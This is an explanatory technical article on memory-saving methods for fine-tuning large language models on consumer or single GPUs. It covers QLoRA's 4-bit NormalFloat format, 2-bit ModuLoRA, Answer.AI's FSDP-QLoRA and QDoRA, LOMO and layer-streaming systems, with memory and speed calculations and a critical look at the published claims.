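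| November 2022 | BLOOM-176B | full | 288 A100s, 80 GB each | 23,040 GB | 2,816 GB |
| December 2022 | OPT-175B | full | 128 A100s, 40 GB each | 5,120 GB | 2,800 GB |
| December 2022 | OPT-30B | full | 64 A100s, 40 GB each | 2,560 GB | 480 GB |
| March 2023 | GPT-NeoX-20B | full, 8-bit AdamW | 16 A100s, 40 or 80 GB each | 640 or 1,280 GB | 200 GB |
| 13 March 2023 | LLaMA 7B (Alpaca) | full | 8 A100s, 80 GB each | 640 GB | 112 GB |
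| 14 March 2023 | LLaMA 7B (Alpaca-LoRA) | LoRA, 8-bit weights | one RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 7 GB |

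## A 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB card

On 23 May 2023, Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington published QLoRA, which made it possible to train adapters for LLaMA 65B on a single workstation card. QLoRA stores the frozen weights in 4 bits, compresses the constants used to quantize them, and moves optimizer state to host memory when the card runs out. It also attaches adapters to every layer of the model, which uses some memory but improves the result.

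### Storing a weight in 4 bits

With only 16 levels, the rounding error depends on where those levels lie. Spacing them evenly is wasteful because a trained model's weights roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with most near zero. Dettmers and colleagues placed the levels closer together around zero, so that about the same number of weights would round to each one. They named this format 4-bit NormalFloat, or NF4.

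They calculated the levels from the quantiles of the normal distribution, which are the points that divide it into slices of equal probability. For k bits, the basic formula is

qᵢ = ½ · [Q(i / (2ᵏ + 1)) + Q((i + 1) / (2ᵏ + 1))],

where Q is the quantile function. They rescaled the results to run from −1 to 1, and treated the negative and positive halves separately so that one level would be exactly zero. To two decimals, the 16 levels are −1, −0.70, −0.53, −0.39, −0.28, −0.18, −0.09, 0, 0.08, 0.16, 0.25, 0.34, 0.44, 0.56, 0.72 and 1.

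The program quantizes the weights in blocks of 64. Suppose the largest absolute value in a block is 0.08 and another weight is 0.02. The program divides 0.02 by 0.08 to get 0.25, then stores the 4-bit code for the nearest level, 0.246. To restore the weight, it multiplies 0.246 by 0.08 and gets 0.0197, an error of less than 2%.

NF4 works well only if the weights are close to normally distributed. Dettmers and colleagues tested each unit's weights in LLaMA 7B for normality, and 7.5% of the units failed, compared with the 5% expected to fail by chance if all the weights were normal. They also compared formats on models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The average was 27.41 with NF4, 29.48 and 31.07 with two ordinary 4-bit floating-point formats, and 34.34 with evenly spaced integers. The comparison has no 16-bit figure,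 so it doesn't show how much NF4 raises perplexity over 16-bit weights.

Each block also needs its scaling constant, 0.08 in the example. A 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds 0.5 bits per weight. Double quantization reduces this by quantizing the constants too. It stores them in 8 bits, in groups of 256, and each group has one 32-bit constant of its own. The cost per weight is then

8/64 + 32/(64 · 256) ≈ 0.127 bits.

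The saving of 0.373 bits per weight looks small, but it comes to about 3 GB for a 65B model.

### What a layer computes

For an input X, a QLoRA layer computes

Y = X · dequant(dequant(c₁, c₂), W₄) + X · L₁ · L₂.

Here W₄ holds the 4-bit weights, c₂ the 8-bit block constants and c₁ the 32-bit constants for the groups. L₁ and L₂ are the two small matrices of the adapter. The inner "dequant" restores the block constants, and the outer one uses them to restore the weights as 16-bit numbers. The program uses the 4-bit format only for storage and does all the matrix multiplication in bfloat16.

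The backward pass has to restore the frozen weights again, although the optimizer updates only L₁ and L₂.

The choice of 16-bit format matters. Dettmers and colleagues warn in the notes to their code that computing in fp16 can make training unstable, and report that only 80% of their LLaMA 7B runs in fp16 finished without error.

Restoring the weights twice per step slows training. *AQLoRA* (2026), which proposes a faster variant, cites several studies in which QLoRA trains at 0.7 to 0.8 times the speed of 16-bit LoRA. The torchtune speeds for Llama 3.1 8B on an RTX 4090 give a ratio of 0.78. On a card with room for the 16-bit weights, a QLoRA run therefore takes about 25% to 40% longer than a LoRA run.

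LoRA users usually attached adapters only to the query and value matrices, two of the attention matrices in each layer. When Dettmers and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on the Alpaca data, this setup performed worse than full fine-tuning. Adapters on all the linear layers matched full fine-tuning, and the rank r made no visible difference. They used a rank of 64 for their main runs.

### Adding up the memory

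Rank-64 adapters on every layer add about 0.8 billion trainable parameters to LLaMA 65B and 0.5 billion to LLaMA 33B. At 12 bytes each, these take 9.6 GB and 5.9 GB respectively. The table shows how each measure reduces the total memory. The last row is the total that Dettmers and colleagues give for one 512-token example with checkpointing, and the other rows are calculated from the byte counts.

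| Step | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 12 bytes per parameter | 396 GB | 780 GB |
| Freeze the 16-bit weights and train adapters | 72 GB | 140 GB |
| Store the frozen weights in 4 bits, with 32-bit constants | 24.4 GB | 46.2 GB |
| Quantize the constants | 22.9 GB | 43.1 GB |
| Published total, including activations | 24.7 GB | 45.0 GB |

The remaining 2 GB or so is probably activations and parts of the model that stay in 16 bits. Without double quantization, the 65B total would have been 48 GB, filling the card. Even with it, little memory is left, and longer examples soon use it up.

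The 33B model needs slightly more than the 24 GB of memory on a gaming card. Paged optimizers make up the difference with NVIDIA's unified memory, which moves data between the GPU and host memory in pages, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. The 33B model has 3.9 GB of optimizer state that can move to host memory this way, which is more than the shortfall.

Dettmers and colleagues found that paged optimizers trained a 65B model as fast as ordinary ones on 48 GB cards with a batch size of 16. They did not measure how much training slows when paging occurs. They say paging is rare and happens only with long examples.

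Their results tables also list 41 GB for the finished 65B model, although its 4-bit weights and adapters should take about 35 GB. They don't explain the difference. *ModuLoRA* (Yin, Dong and colleagues, 2024) supports the lower figure. It reports 36.7 GB for training a 65B model with QLoRA, using much smaller adapters and 128-token examples.

### How long the runs took

Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to train a family of chatbots called Guanaco, with 7B to 65B parameters. They trained on OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers, and kept only the best reply at each turn, which left 9,846 examples. They report that the 33B model trains in less than 12 hours on one consumer card and the 65B model in 24 hours on one professional card.

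Both runs took 1,875 steps of 16 examples, or about three passes over the data. At a limit of 512 tokens per example, each run processed at most 15.4 million tokens, three times the standard job. If the examples filled the limit, the standard job would take less than 4 hours for the 33B model on 24 GB and about 8 hours for the 65B model on 48 GB. These estimates are optimistic, because shorter examples would mean fewer tokens processed per hour. Even so, the standard job would probably take less than a day for the 65B model.

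Dettmers and colleagues don't name the cards or report how much host memory they used. In *ModuLoRA*, Yin, Dong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the smaller LLaMA model (they call it 30B) on one RTX 3090 and the 65B model on one RTX A6000, with weights in 3 or 4 bits. Their result supports the memory claim, though not the training times. They later wrote that they had released a first version of their method in April 2023, a month before QLoRA.

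### The claim of undiminished quality

The QLoRA abstract describes fine-tuning a 65B model on one card "while preserving full 16-bit finetuning task performance". At 65B, the experiments support this claim less directly than the wording suggests.

Dettmers and colleagues made their systematic comparison with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa and T5, two older model families, at sizes up to 3B. Measured by ROUGE-L, which counts overlap with a reference answer, the 3B version of T5 scored 54.9 on a collection of written tasks with full fine-tuning, 55.4 with 16-bit LoRA and 55.3 with QLoRA. For the 11B version, they used a published full fine-tuning score of 62.0 rather than repeating the run. QLoRA reached 60.9 and 16-bit LoRA 60.7, so the 4-bit weights probably did not cause the gap. For LLaMA, they compared QLoRA with full fine-tuning only at 7B, on the Alpaca data. They acknowledge that, because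 of the cost, they did not establish that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning at 33B and 65B.

At these larger sizes, "QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" compares QLoRA with 16-bit LoRA instead, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. It reports scores for models trained on either Alpaca or FLAN v2, a large collection of tasks written as instructions. The table also shows the models' scores without fine-tuning.

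| Model | Untuned | Alpaca, 16-bit LoRA | Alpaca, QLoRA | FLAN v2, 16-bit LoRA | FLAN v2, QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 44.5 |
| LLaMA 13B | 46.9 | 47.2 | 47.5 | 50.6 | 50.7 |
| LLaMA 33B | 57.8 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 63.4 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 63.9 |

Both methods averaged 53.0 (the paper gives 53.1 for QLoRA), with individual differences ranging from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. An ordinary 4-bit floating-point format averaged 52.2, so the design of NF4 made a difference.

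The 65B row, however, is weak evidence that QLoRA learns as well as 16-bit LoRA. Fine-tuning hardly helped this model on MMLU, and three of the four tuned versions scored below the untuned one. The comparison mainly shows that training on 4-bit weights harmed the model's existing knowledge no more than training on 16-bit weights did. LLaMA 7B with FLAN v2 is a better test of learning. Its score rose by 10.5 points with 16-bit LoRA and by 9.4 with QLoRA. That suggests a small loss, but the published scores have no error ranges, and a difference of about one point could be chance.

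The best-known result is that Guanaco 65B reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on the Vicuna benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4.4 percentage points. The benchmark has only 80 prompts, and GPT-4 scored both chatbots' answers out of ten. Dettmers and colleagues write that current chatbot benchmarks "are not trustworthy". GPT-4 tended to favour the answer it read first, and Guanaco's score was 101.9% in one order and 96.7% in the other. GPT-4 also ranked Guanaco 7B last of eight chatbots, while human raters ranked it about level with the 33B version on the same prompts.

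Even a more reliable benchmark couldn't measure how 4-bit training affected quality, because there was no 16-bit Guanaco for comparison. The chatbot scores are better evidence of the effect of the training data, which could determine whether someone with one card got a competitive chatbot or a poor one. When Dettmers and colleagues trained the same 65B model by the same method on other datasets, it scored 70.7% with Alpaca and only 48.4% with FLAN v2.

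### Later tests of 4-bit training

Research from 2026 supports the claim that QLoRA comes close to 16-bit LoRA, at least for smaller models. *AQLoRA* tests six models, from 1.4B to 14B parameters, on eight sets of common-sense questions. Its quality setting, which keeps adapters on every layer, matched QLoRA on every model and came within a point of 16-bit LoRA, so QLoRA must also have been close to 16-bit LoRA on those tests.

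Quality can still drop after training if users merge the adapter into the 4-bit weights to run one compact model, because rounding can erase small changes. *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) compares the same kind of model before and after such a merge and reports a loss of quality. Keeping the adapter separate avoids this problem.

The method proposed there adjusts the 4-bit weights during training, so the final model needs no conversion. Its best version beat 16-bit fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MASSIVE, a test of understanding spoken commands. The 16-bit models did better on AlpacaEval, which rates open-ended answers, though only slightly for Llama.

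The 2023 LLaMA results may not hold for newer models, because some models degrade more than others when stored in 4 bits, even before fine-tuning. *Calibration and Transformation-Free Weight-Only LLMs Quantization via Dynamic Grouping* (2025) includes measurements with bitsandbytes, the library that QLoRA uses. Average perplexity over three datasets rose from 13.50 to 14.20 for a 3B model, but from 46.10 to 71.05 for Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. One dataset accounts for most of Gemma's increase, but its perplexity also rose on another, from 14.17 to 17.22. Fine-tuning can recover some of the loss, though how much may vary by model. Consistent with these differences between models, Unsloth advises against using 4-bit QLoRA for the Qwen3.5 models.

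### Two bits on a 24 GB card

At 2 bits each, 65 billion weights take about 16 GB, which leaves some room on a gaming card. QLoRA's format was designed for 4 bits, but ModuLoRA works with any quantization method that provides a way to restore a layer's weights. It restores them in 16 bits for the forward pass, discards them after use and restores them again for the backward pass, so it never holds more than one layer at full size.

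This design let the team adopt better quantization methods as they appeared. Yin and colleagues began with OPTQ, which quantizes a weight matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error. For 2-bit quantization they used QuIP#, which multiplies the weights by random orthogonal matrices to spread out unusually large values, then encodes groups of weights together.

Yinn and colleagues (the same team, with the first author's name spelled differently) report that fine-tuning LLaMA 65B then took 21.8 GB. They describe this as only about 6% of the memory that LoRA needs, but their LoRA figure is 360.4 GB, far more than the 130 GB that the weights take up in 16 bits. The 2-bit run needs about a sixth of those 130 GB.

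The 21.8 GB figure is for one 128-token example per batch. With checkpointing, a 512-token example should add less than a gigabyte, so the standard job would probably also fit on a 24 GB card. The team lists Titan, RTX 3090 and A6000 cards without matching them to particular runs, and gives no training times, so it is unknown how long the job would take. The result is good evidence that a 65B model fits on one gaming card, but it doesn't establish the minimum hardware for a job of known length.

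The 2-bit 65B model remained accurate on MNLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It answered 91.85% correctly, compared with 91.36% for QLoRA and 91.55% for LoRA on 8-bit weights. Results were worse for smaller models and on harder tasks. On MNLI, the 7B model scored 88.50% in 2 bits and 89.28% with QLoRA. On a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, the 2-bit 13B model scored 33.8, compared with 36.8 in 8 bits and 37.1 without fine-tuning.

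The quantization method matters much more below 4 bits. In *LowRA* (2025), adapting QLoRA to fewer bits raised one error score for Llama 2 7B from 6.22 at 4 bits to 8.67 at 2.25 bits and 9.17 at 2 bits. LowRA's own method scored 7.13 with only 1.9 bits per weight. For BART-large, a much smaller and older model, 2-bit QLoRA training failed to converge on one of two datasets.

Other groups had also gone below 4 bits with larger models by then. *LQ-LoRA* (Guo et al., 2024) reports only minor losses in performance below 3 bits for Llama 2 models, including the 70B version. The compressed 70B model, at 2.75 bits per weight not counting its adapters, needed 27 GB, slightly too much for a 24 GB card. *ApiQ* (2024) reports promising results from fine-tuning a 2-bit Llama 2 70B on one 80 GB A100, without any other memory-saving techniques.

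The date of ModuLoRA's 24 GB result matters because another group claimed to be first. In *Efficient finetuning of Llama 3 with FSDP QDoRA* (2024), Answer.AI wrote that its March 2024 system had made it possible for the first time to fine-tune 70B models on gaming cards. The September 2023 version of the ModuLoRA paper doesn't contradict this, because it reports fine-tuning a 65B model only on 48 GB and mentions 2-bit training as a future possibility.

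The 24 GB claim first appears in the revision of 10 March 2024. Four days later, *Enabling 70B Finetuning on Consumer GPUs* (Warner, Whitaker and Turgutlu, 2024) described Answer.AI's two-card system as recently announced. ModuLoRA's result therefore came a few days earlier at most. Yinn and colleagues also claim that their method can fine-tune a 70B model on one 24 GB card, but their published measurements stop at 65B. If memory use grows in proportion to model size, a 70B model would take about 23.5 of the card's 24 GB.

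## A 70-billion-parameter model on two gaming cards

At 4 bits per weight, Llama 2 70B takes 35 GB, 11 GB more than an RTX 3090 or 4090 holds. A 48 GB workstation card can hold the model, but Answer.AI warned in *You can now train a 70b language model at home* that even a 65B model left room only for short examples and very small batches, which made training slow.

Two gaming cards also have 48 GB in total, so splitting the model across them adds no memory. The system Answer.AI announced on 6 March 2024 therefore depended on host memory as much as on the second card.

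### Three ways to use several cards

The older method of placing some layers on each card leaves one of the two cards idle at any moment, but the 4-bit weights fit, at 17.5 GB per card. So in principle, people could already train adapters for a 70B model on two gaming cards before March 2024, though slowly. Answer.AI claimed only that its system was the first to train such a model "efficiently" on a desktop computer. Its co-founder Jeremy Howard omitted "efficiently" when he repeated the claim in April.

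Distributed Data Parallel (DDP) puts a full copy of the model on every card, and each card processes different training examples. With a 2B model, which takes 4 GB, four cards train about four times as fast as one. A 4-bit 70B model is too large for DDP on gaming cards because a full copy does not fit on one card.

The table compares both methods with FSDP.

| Method | What each of two cards keeps | 4-bit 70B weights per card | Cards working at once |
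|---|---|---|---|
| Layers placed card by card | half of the layers | 17.5 GB | one |
| DDP | the whole model | 35 GB | both |
| FSDP | half of every layer | 17.5 GB | both |

Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, so each layer takes about 0.44 GB in 4 bits, and each card stores half of it, 0.22 GB. To compute a layer, each card copies the missing half from the other card and converts the weights to 16 bits. The cards exchange the weights in 4 bits, which takes a quarter of the traffic of 16-bit weights. Each card can fetch the next layer while it computes the current one, so the exchange adds no time if the fetch finishes before the calculation does.

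### Making FSDP accept 4-bit weights

QLoRA appeared in May 2023, but Howard and QLoRA's first author, Tim Dettmers, did not discuss combining it with FSDP until late that year. Answer.AI blamed the delay on incentives, saying that large companies already had data-centre cards and academics could hardly publish a combination of existing tools as new research. Combining the two was also harder than the team expected.

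FSDP could split only floating-point numbers, while the bitsandbytes library packed its 4-bit weights into 8-bit integers. In early 2024 Benjamin Warner of Answer.AI and Titus von Koeller of Hugging Face independently solved this by leaving the bits unchanged and labeling them as a floating-point type. One 16-bit number then holds four weights. Hugging Face's documentation gives eight, which is correct only for a 32-bit number. The number's apparent value is meaningless, so converting it to another floating-point format scrambles the weights. Warner and colleagues therefore stress that the storage format must match the one FSDP uses for the model's parameters.

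A 4-bit code also can't be converted back to a weight without the scaling constant for its block, and FSDP didn't copy these constants when it split the model. The team had every card quantize the weights itself, so that each card had the constants. They also attached the constants to the layer instead of to the weights, because FSDP splits the weights. Each card therefore holds the constants for the entire model, which take up about 1.1 GB with double quantization.

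Loading the model was also a problem because FSDP starts by default with a full copy for each card, and two 16-bit copies of a 70B model take up 280 GB. FSDP has an option to load only one copy, but bitsandbytes still needed the whole model on one GPU to quantize it. Warner and colleagues changed the program to read and quantize one layer at a time. The first card's process moves each quantized layer to host memory, while the other card's process discards the weights and keeps only their shapes and constants.

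The last obstacle was that the bitsandbytes library quantized weights whenever they arrived on a GPU, even if they were already in 4 bits. Offloading brings the same weights back to the GPU at every step, so they were quantized repeatedly, which turned the trained model into random numbers. Adding a marker to each weight to record whether it was already quantized solved the problem.

### Memory on each card

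Hugging Face's *Fully Sharded Data Parallel* gives memory measurements for fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on two cards, with two 2,048-token sequences per card and small adapters on every linear layer. Each card needed 35.6 GB without offloading, which is more than a gaming card has. Offloading reduced this to 19.6 GB per card, and the run used about 107 GB of host memory.

The difference of 16 GB is close to the 17.5 GB that half of the 4-bit weights should take, so almost all of the remaining 19.6 GB must be something other than weights. By EleutherAI's formula, the activations saved at checkpoints take about 5.4 GB, and the scaling constants add about 1 GB. Hugging Face doesn't break down the rest. At these settings, splitting the 35 GB model over two cards was not enough, and Answer.AI called offloading "absolutely necessary" for gaming cards.

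Warner and colleagues needed just over 128 GB of host memory to split the model across two GPUs, and about 110 GB once training had started. They suggest using 10 to 20 GB of disk space to cover the initial peak. With that, a desktop with 128 GB of memory is just large enough.

Offloading need not slow such a run much. If each card has its own 26 GB-per-second connection, it can fetch its 17.5 GB share of the weights from host memory in about 0.7 seconds, and the other card's share in another 0.7. A forward and a backward pass together involve about 2.7 seconds of transfers. With Hugging Face's batches, the two cards process 8,192 tokens in those two passes, so the standard job would include about 28 minutes of transfers. The transfers would take longer on a desktop with slower connections.

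*Efficiently fine-tune Llama 3 with PyTorch FSDP and Q-Lora* (2024) gives a total training time for Llama 3 70B, but on four A10Gs, which are data-centre cards with 24 GB each. Training used 3,072-token sequences and needed 22 GB on each card, plus 127 GB of host memory. Three passes over a dataset of about 10,000 examples took 45 hours, or 15 hours per pass. The standard job would take about as long if these examples averaged 512 tokens, and longer if they were shorter.

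The tutorial also gives a time of about an hour for 40 steps. At that rate, the standard job would take 5 hours if each step processes eight sequences, as the settings indicate, or 21 hours if each processes two, as the accompanying text says. Two cards of the same kind would take roughly twice as long. The author estimates that four H100s, which would not need offloading, would complete all three passes in about 1.25 hours.

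Marie (2024), in *Multi-GPU Fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 70B with FSDP and QLoRA*, also got the method to work on gaming cards, using two rented RTX 3090s and, in his words, "a lot of CPU RAM".

### Problems with the first version

Answer.AI announced its system without benchmarks, which it postponed to a later article because it kept improving the code. It called the training script a preview and advised anyone uncomfortable with debugging models to wait a few months. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, lists early users' reports of a crash on two RTX 4090s, which drew 39 comments, and of a training run that ran out of memory.

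The team had also found that memory use rose faster than sequence length, until a quantized model needed more memory than an unquantized one. This happened even without FSDP, so the cause was in bitsandbytes. A later version of bitsandbytes fixed a bug that had made QLoRA reserve memory for activations it didn't need. The developers expected the fix to save 10.1 GB per 1,024-token sequence for a 70B model, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI.

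This may be the problem that Answer.AI saw, but the two descriptions don't quite match. The expected saving grows only in proportion to sequence length. It is also much larger than the 1.3 GB saved for such a sequence when training with checkpointing, so the developers probably assumed training without it, whereas Answer.AI used checkpointing.

Saving the result was also awkward. According to Hugging Face, users couldn't merge the adapter into the model while using FSDP, and the 8-bit paged optimizer caused an error when the program saved its progress. *Efficiently fine-tune Llama 3 with PyTorch FSDP and Q-Lora* warns that GPU memory use rises by about 10% when the program saves the finished model. If training already uses 22 GB, that increase takes up all the memory on a 24 GB card. Merging the adapter afterwards may require more than 192 GB of host memory, so a machine that can train the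 adapter may not be able to merge it.

### The follow-up with QDoRA

On 22 April 2024, Answer.AI added another kind of adapter to the system. DoRA separates the size of each column of a weight matrix from its direction, and computes with

m · (W₀ + BA) / ‖W₀ + BA‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of each column and m a trained vector with one size per column. Full fine-tuning can change size and direction independently, while LoRA tends to change them together. QDoRA applies this to frozen 4-bit weights, and in Answer.AI's tests it trained about 2% as many parameters as the model contains.

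*Efficient finetuning of Llama 3 with FSDP QDoRA* compares several methods on Llama 2 7B, using school mathematics problems from the Orca-Math dataset. Each score is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model answered correctly.

| Method | 10,000 training problems | 100,000 training problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, then 4-bit quantization | 14.0% | 16.8% |
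| QLoRA | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| QDoRA | 17.6% | 31.2% |
| Llama-Pro (added layers, 4-bit base) | 13.4% | 13.4% |

Without any training, the model scored 6.8%, or 8% with five worked examples in the prompt.

QLoRA's poor result may have more to do with the settings than with the method. The team lists a single learning rate of 0.00001 for most of its experiments and didn't tune it for each method. Hugging Face's 70B example uses a rate ten times as high for QLoRA, and the Llama 3 tutorial uses one twenty times as high. QDoRA's lead over full fine-tuning is also uncertain. A five-point gap on 500 problems could be chance, and the team expected the two methods to perform about equally well after tuning.

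For Llama 3 8B, Answer.AI published only training-error curves, which showed lower error with QDoRA than with QLoRA. It published no results for a 70B model, although its training script accepted one. The experiments therefore don't show how good a 70B model trained on two gaming cards would be.

The speeds in the follow-up are for generating text with the tuned 7B models, not for training them. On one A5000 workstation card, a QDoRA model with a separate adapter generated 76 tokens per second. Merging the adapter into 16-bit weights raised this to 546 but lost the memory saving. Quantizing the merged model to 4 bits again, with a different method, restored the saving and raised the speed to 1,122. The merged model solved 42% of 50 test problems and the unmerged one 24%, although merging shouldn't change the answers much. With so few problems, chance could explain part of the gap, or the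 experimental code for separate adapters may have had a bug.

### From demonstration to packaged software

By 14 March 2024, eight days after the announcement, Warner and colleagues had reported initial support in development versions of the Axolotl package and Hugging Face's libraries. Axolotl's users had already used the code to train Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. On 20 March, LLaMA Factory, a fine-tuning program with a web interface, listed support for 70B models on two 24 GB cards.

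A two-week gap between demonstration and packaged software was not unusual. LLaMA Factory had added QLoRA on 3 June 2023, 11 days after QLoRA was published. The combination of QLoRA and FSDP did not appear for more than nine months, so most of the delay came before there was a working version to copy.

After that, switching to a new model could take little work. When Meta released Llama 3 in April, Answer.AI's users only had to change the model name in the command. LLaMA Factory supported Llama 3 within a day of its release, and Qwen3 on the day it was released.

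Changes in the underlying software can still make manual work necessary again. *Making FSDP2 and QLoRA Work Together* (2025) presents a script that manually applies FSDP2, PyTorch's newer version of FSDP, to train Llama 3.1 8B on two GPUs.

### Two gaming cards in 2026

The *FSDP-QLoRA* page in Hugging Face's current bitsandbytes documentation still describes two 24 GB cards as enough for models of up to 70 billion parameters. A single 32 GB gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, can't hold the 35 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model. Two of them can, with about 13 GB left on each card after its half of the weights and the scaling constants.

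That might be enough to train without offloading. Hugging Face measured 35.6 GB, which is still too much for a 32 GB card, but that was with 4,096 tokens per card. With one 512-token example instead, the activations saved at checkpoints would take 4.7 GB less, bringing the total to about 31 GB, and other working memory should shrink too. This total is calculated, not measured, and leaves very little margin.

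Fewer new models are this size, however. LLaMA Factory's list of supported models includes Llama 3.3 at 70B and Qwen2 at 72B, but no Qwen3 model between 32B and 80B and no Qwen3.5 model between 35B and 122B. Llama 4 starts at 109B. In 4 bits, a 27B model can fit on one gaming card, but the 122B model takes 61 GB. That would leave only 3 GB across two 32 GB cards, so at least part of the model has to stay in host memory.

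## Keeping the model in main memory: full fine-tuning and models above 100 billion parameters

Answer.AI's two-card system kept 4-bit weights in host memory and trained only adapters. Full fine-tuning with Adam takes at least 12 bytes per parameter, so a 27B model needs at least 324 GB and a 120B model about 1.4 TB. No single graphics card has that much memory, but a computer can have that much host memory. In 2026, two research groups published systems that keep the whole training state in host memory and use one GPU for the arithmetic. In these systems, host memory limits model size, and the link between host memory and the GPU can limit training speed.

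### Full fine-tuning without optimizer state

In 2023 another method had already made full fine-tuning of a 65B model possible on gaming cards, by shrinking the training state instead of moving it. *Full Parameter Fine-tuning for Large Language Models with Limited Resources* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD updates each weight by w ← w − ηg, so it doesn't need to store Adam's running averages.

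The fine-tuning method LOMO stores almost no gradients. As soon as the backward pass has computed the gradient for one weight matrix, LOMO updates that matrix and discards the gradient. For LLaMA 7B, with activation checkpointing and eight 512-token examples, AdamW took 102.2 GB, SGD 52.0 GB and LOMO 14.6 GB. The weights took up 12.6 GB of LOMO's total.

LLaMA 65B then fits on eight RTX 3090s. Each card holds about 16 GB of weights, and memory use peaked at 19.2 GB per card. The eight cards together processed about 39 tokens per second, so the standard job would take 36 hours. Most of that time probably goes to exchanging weights between the cards. A single RTX 3090 trained the 7B model at 770 tokens per second. If speed fell only in proportion to model size, each of the eight cards would process about 80 tokens per second with the 65B model, but the measured speed was 4.9 per card.

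Training programs usually measure the size of the whole gradient and scale it down if it is too large, so that one unusual batch can't damage the model. LOMO can't do this in a single backward pass, because it discards gradients early and never has the whole gradient in memory. It must either run the backward pass twice, once to measure the gradient and once to update the model, or limit each value separately, which can change the direction of the update.

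SGD also has a reputation for training language models poorly. Lv and colleagues argue that this matters less in fine-tuning, because the model starts near a good solution and a large model's error changes smoothly with its weights. Under that assumption, two small steps on two examples have almost the same effect as one step on both, so SGD gains some of the stability of a larger batch. They acknowledge that SGD is not guaranteed to do as well as a modern optimizer.

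The tests by Lv and colleagues don't settle whether LOMO gives better results than LoRA. On six language-understanding tasks with 1,000 training examples each, the 65B model averaged 61.3% untuned, 89.0% with LoRA and 89.9% with LOMO. But they used LoRA with a rank of only 2 and applied it only to the query and value matrices, a placement that Dettmers and colleagues had found too weak. They also list six combinations of learning rate and warm-up for LOMO but only one for LoRA, and report the best results. They didn't compare LOMO with full fine-tuning using AdamW.

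### One layer at a time

LOMO still keeps every weight on a GPU. Layer streaming doesn't, because a GPU computes one layer at a time and needs only that layer's weights. In the MegaTrain system of Yuan and colleagues, a training step works like this:

1. The GPU receives the first layer's weights from host memory and runs the whole batch through the layer. Meanwhile, the second layer's weights arrive in another buffer.
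2. The GPU drops the first layer's weights, computes the second layer, and continues to the end of the model. It saves activations only every few layers.
3. For the backward pass, the GPU takes the last block of layers, fetches their weights again and recomputes the missing activations from the nearest saved point.
4. It fetches the same layers once more, in reverse order, to compute their gradients. Each layer's gradients go to host memory immediately.
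5. The GPU repeats this for the earlier blocks, while the computer's main processor adds up the gradients and applies the Adam update.

The main processor runs Adam because updating a weight takes little arithmetic but needs the weight, its gradient and both of its running averages. Moving all of these to the GPU and back would take longer than the calculation.

PyTorch isn't designed for this, since it normally records the whole forward pass and needs the weights to be on the GPU when the backward pass begins. Yuan and colleagues replaced this record with reusable templates, which contain a layer's operations but no weights. The program attaches a template to each layer's weights when they arrive on the GPU.

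GPU memory use then depends on layer width and batch size, but not on the number of layers. When Yuan and colleagues extended a model from 28 layers to 180, increasing it from 7.6B to 43B parameters, the allocated GPU memory stayed at 3.83 GB and the arithmetic speed fell by a fifth.

In principle, even a 4 GB laptop card could train adapters for Llama 3.1 8B this way, if the examples are short. Two of the model's layers take less than 1 GB in 16 bits, and the output layer takes about another 1 GB. The computer would need about 16 GB of main memory for the weights alone.

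Host memory becomes the limit on model size. *Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026) gives the minimum for full fine-tuning as 1.2 TB for a 100B model and 3.6 TB for a 300B model. Horizon-LM is an earlier version of MegaTrain. The two papers report the same speeds and accuracy scores for the 7B and 14B models, so they count as one result.

### How fast the link has to be

Streaming costs no time if each layer's weights arrive before the GPU has finished the previous layer. Suppose a layer has p parameters and a batch has N tokens. The forward pass takes about 2pN arithmetic operations, and the 16-bit weights take up 2p bytes. If the GPU performs F operations per second and the link carries B bytes per second, the transfer stays hidden when

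2p / B ≤ 2pN / F, or N ≥ F / B.

The size of the layer cancels out, so the number of tokens needed in a batch depends on the speeds of the GPU and the link. A faster GPU on the same link needs a larger batch.

The table applies this condition to three of the machines tested. The H800 is an 80 GB data-centre card, and the GH200 combines a GPU and a main processor with a very fast link between them. Arithmetic speed was measured during training and is given in trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS). The H800 figures come from *LazyTrain* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which builds on MegaTrain.

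| Machine | Link speed, one direction | Arithmetic speed | Tokens needed per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH200 | about 450 GB/s, nominal | 264 TFLOPS | 600 |
| RTX 3090 | 16 GB/s, nominal | 35 TFLOPS | 2,200 |
| H800 | 12 GB/s, measured | 220 TFLOPS | 18,300 |

Links can be much slower than their nominal speeds. The H800's PCIe Gen5 connection should carry about 64 GB per second in each direction, but Wu and colleagues measured 12 GB per second and planned their transfers around that figure.

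Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) saw the same relationship between GPU speed and link bandwidth in *LLMQ*. They trained a 7B model on an RTX 4090 and on an RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card with 16 GB of memory. The 5060 Ti has the same link bandwidth as the 4090 but only about a third of its arithmetic speed. It reached 70% of its theoretical speed, compared with 61% for the 4090, although it had to keep more of the model in host memory.

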